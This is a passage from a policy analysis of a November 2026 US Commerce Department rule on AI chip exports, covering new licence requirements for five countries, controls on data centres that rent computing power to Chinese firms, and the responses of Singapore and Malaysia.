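The administration was also under political pressure. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to the smuggling of chips to China and predictions of intense oversight by Congress. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP and had criticised the chip talks with the UAE, welcomed the rule. The committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was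 Exploiting* (2026) quotes him as saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

The rule is provisional, as the AI Diffusion Rule was. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the rule afterwards.

### Licences for five more countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wrote that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Public evidence of this risk in Malaysia and Singapore includes the $390 million server fraud case and the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records. The risk in Brazil is less obvious.

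BIS also restored the older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, the Gulf monarchies and Vietnam. For most other countries that the 2025 rule would have capped, the new rule requires no licence based on destination alone. This ends the split in the EU's single market that the European Commission had objected to.

The Secretary of Commerce may add any country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

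BIS also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion. The penalties it listed were import restrictions, new licence requirements, blacklisting of the companies involved and "downgrading the country's status" under US export controls. The Commerce Department had also used the word "downgrading" in May 2025, to complain about the caps' effect on friendly countries. Under the 2025 rule, a government could double its cap by giving Washington assurances. Cooperation now helps a government avoid a penalty, but the new rule's summary mentions no reward for it.

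Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries don't need the new licences for the five countries, as long as the supplier reports the shipment. BIS has published instructions for submitting an "exclusion note" and warns that the instructions may change.

The November rule is better for American cloud companies than the AI Diffusion Rule because it has no equivalent of the 7% limit, so Oracle could put 15% or 30% of its chips in Malaysia. Companies from the former listed allies are worse off. A German cloud company could have sought universal approval in 2025 on nearly the same terms as an American one, but it now needs licences to build in Malaysia.

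Chip designers in the five countries face a further restriction. Under an earlier rule, a factory that makes or packages an advanced processor for a designer BIS has not approved must presume the processor is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. To stop companies from using factories in third countries to get around the controls, BIS has now given factories fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. A Malaysian start-up with no link to China could find it harder to have its chips made, which matters because designing chips at home is one way for a country to depend less on Nvidia.

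### Data centres with Chinese customers

Most of the new rule deals with rented chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had not controlled these before because it had issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in a Malaysian data centre.

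BIS has not fully reversed its old position, since it regulates the sale of the chips and not their rental. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed destination. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

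Significant means more than 12 million TPP, which is a very small amount compared with the country cap:

| Measure | 12 million TPP is equal to |
|---|---|
| H100 chips | about 758 |
| GB300 chips | 200 |
| Rubin chips | about 86, or one 72-chip rack with 14 chips to spare |
| Electricity, for H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each | about 1.1 megawatts |
| Share of the country cap | 1.5% |

A developer with 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the 2025 rule's threshold for advanced models. A Chinese company below the 758-chip limit could still adapt existing models or run them for a modest number of users. The data centre capacity that CSIS expected ByteDance to lease in Malaysia by 2027 could power about 450,000 H100s, almost 600 times the limit.

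The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS considers these systems harmless. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs a lot of computing power for them, so the exemption could cover a large part of its demand. The exemption will also be hard to police, since a company can switch the same chips between recommending videos and training a language model.

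BIS anticipated that customers might spread their work across many sites, so the threshold applies to "linked" data centres as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 750 H100s in each of 100 unlinked data centres, or 75,000 in total. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because training needs constant communication between the chips, but it could serve many users, since each site can answer requests separately. BIS wrote that it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold looks much better suited to preventing training. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for companies to comment on.

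The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Jakarta buys chips for Indonesian banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, whoever makes that change may need a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Under BIS's *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product with only a small share of American content is normally outside US export law. BIS removed that exemption for the new control, which therefore covers servers even if they contain little American content.

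Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case. Some of these operators presumably relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed their contracts. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of such past arrangements "significant but contestable".

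### How this differs from a country cap

Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the November rule doesn't set a total for any country, so governments no longer have a figure to plan with. A Malaysian company has to satisfy BIS about its own security, owners and customers, regardless of how many chips other companies in Malaysia have bought. If BIS approves every application, Malaysia could receive ten times its old cap. BIS could also refuse them all, which would leave Malaysian-owned companies with fewer chips than the cap would have allowed.

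The table compares what several buyers would have needed for a large order under the caps with what their location requires now. It assumes that none of them has large Chinese customers.

| Buyer | Under the caps | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish or Indian company at home | Licence within the country cap, or national approval | No licence |
| Malaysian company at home | Licence within the country cap, or national approval | Licence, with no national total |
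| US cloud company in Malaysia | Universal approval, up to 7% of its computing power | No licence if the supplier reports the shipment |
| German cloud company in Malaysia | Universal approval, up to 7% of its computing power | Licence |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Licence within the country cap, or national approval | Licence, with no national total |
| G42 in the UAE | Licence within the country cap, or national approval | No licence until 6 April 2027 |

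India gained more than most countries from the repeal, at least formally. It is in none of the restored country groups and is not one of the five, so Indian buyers don't need a licence just because they are in India. No country limit now applies to Reliance's planned data centre in Gujarat. But the Secretary of Commerce could add India to the list, and the understanding that Indian officials described in June 2026 does not cover future purchases.

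The repeal restored the legal position of 2023 for Saudi Arabia and most of the Gulf. Little changed in practice because Commerce had kept requiring licences there while ignoring the caps, as Humain's approval in November 2025 shows. The UAE has better terms under the July 2026 rule, which lets G42 and other named buyers import chips without a licence.

The new control on data centres also applies to the UAE. It partly replaces the licence conditions on Chinese customers' remote use that Commerce gave up in July. It is weaker in one way, because BIS does not review the buyer beforehand and relies on suppliers to recognise the problem.

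### Conditions on sales to China, and help for exporters

The United States relaxed its export controls on China while the caps were still in the regulations. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, exactly a year after the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS now reviews licence applications to export certain AI chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will deny them.

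BIS requires the exporter to meet several conditions. Making the chips for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better products for American customers. The buyer must show that it has adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance. The condition on factory capacity addresses the worry about scarce supply that Anthropic raised in support of the caps and McGuire later raised about the UAE.

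If BIS had enforced the caps, a Portuguese buyer whose country had used up its allowance would have faced a policy of denial, while a Chinese buyer of these chips can now get an individual review. The two policies cover different ranges of chips, however, and in December 2026 Congress was moving to ban sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips to China.

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales instead of limiting them. Groups of American companies propose packages that combine chips, data centre equipment, AI models and applications, and the government supports the ones it selects, for example with financing. To get this government-backed access, foreign buyers implicitly have to choose American technology for the whole system. The programme has no country quotas, but it doesn't exempt anyone from export controls,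 so the November rule can still restrict a package for Malaysia.

Members of Congress also want to attach a technical condition, the tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in early December 2026.

### Singapore's response

Singapore's government responded to the new rule within a day of its release. On 16 November, a spokesperson said the country does "not condone" companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore was studying the restrictions and seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

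Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further after a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila, saying that his government could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, and would act firmly against firms that used the country to circumvent export controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). This is a real concession, even without details of who would do the checking, because few governments like foreign officials inspecting businesses on their territory. Checking how a company uses its chips is also more intrusive than checking where they are.

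Singapore has a lot to lose from the crackdown. Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that it could end the region's data centre boom. In November, the US government also blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that had been building a large data centre in Malaysia, and six affiliates on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China.

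### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the American rule. The country's data centre industry has attracted almost $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington about the licensing requirements and about data centres that provide services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Much of the Malaysian industry makes its money from such services.

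Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) also reports that the ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements. A day later, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would work with customs to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). By 1 December, Malaysia had ordered the 117 projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted companies.

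Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to anything that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he had given the same message to Trump in Manila, and to the US secretary of state and trade representative. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he pointed to Google's $15 billion project in the country.

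Anwar may not have been talking about the November rule. He described a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may be exported only to the United States. BIS did not demand this, and its controls concern chips going into Malaysia and the customers of its data centres. Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation, since he also referred to "existing agreements", or he may have mixed the two up. His acceptance of the condition is therefore weak evidence that Malaysia agrees to the new licences. His refusal is easier to interpret, because it would conflict with any American demand to keep Chinese investors out.

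Johari's main complaint was that Malaysia could not be expected to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and he proposed that the United States supply a list of importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysian regulators and customs officials lack complete records of Nvidia's data centre customers in the country. Malaysia had imposed its own controls on the export and transit of advanced AI chips in July 2025, and had enforced them for more than a year without knowing exactly which chips had entered the country.

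The new licensing system should produce part of such a list. BIS will see the names of Malaysian buyers in licence applications and of American buyers in suppliers' reports, and could share them. But these names will cover only chips shipped since 19 November 2026. For the 18 months in which Commerce ignored its own worldwide licence requirement, the names would have to come mostly from the sales records of Nvidia and the companies that build and resell its servers.
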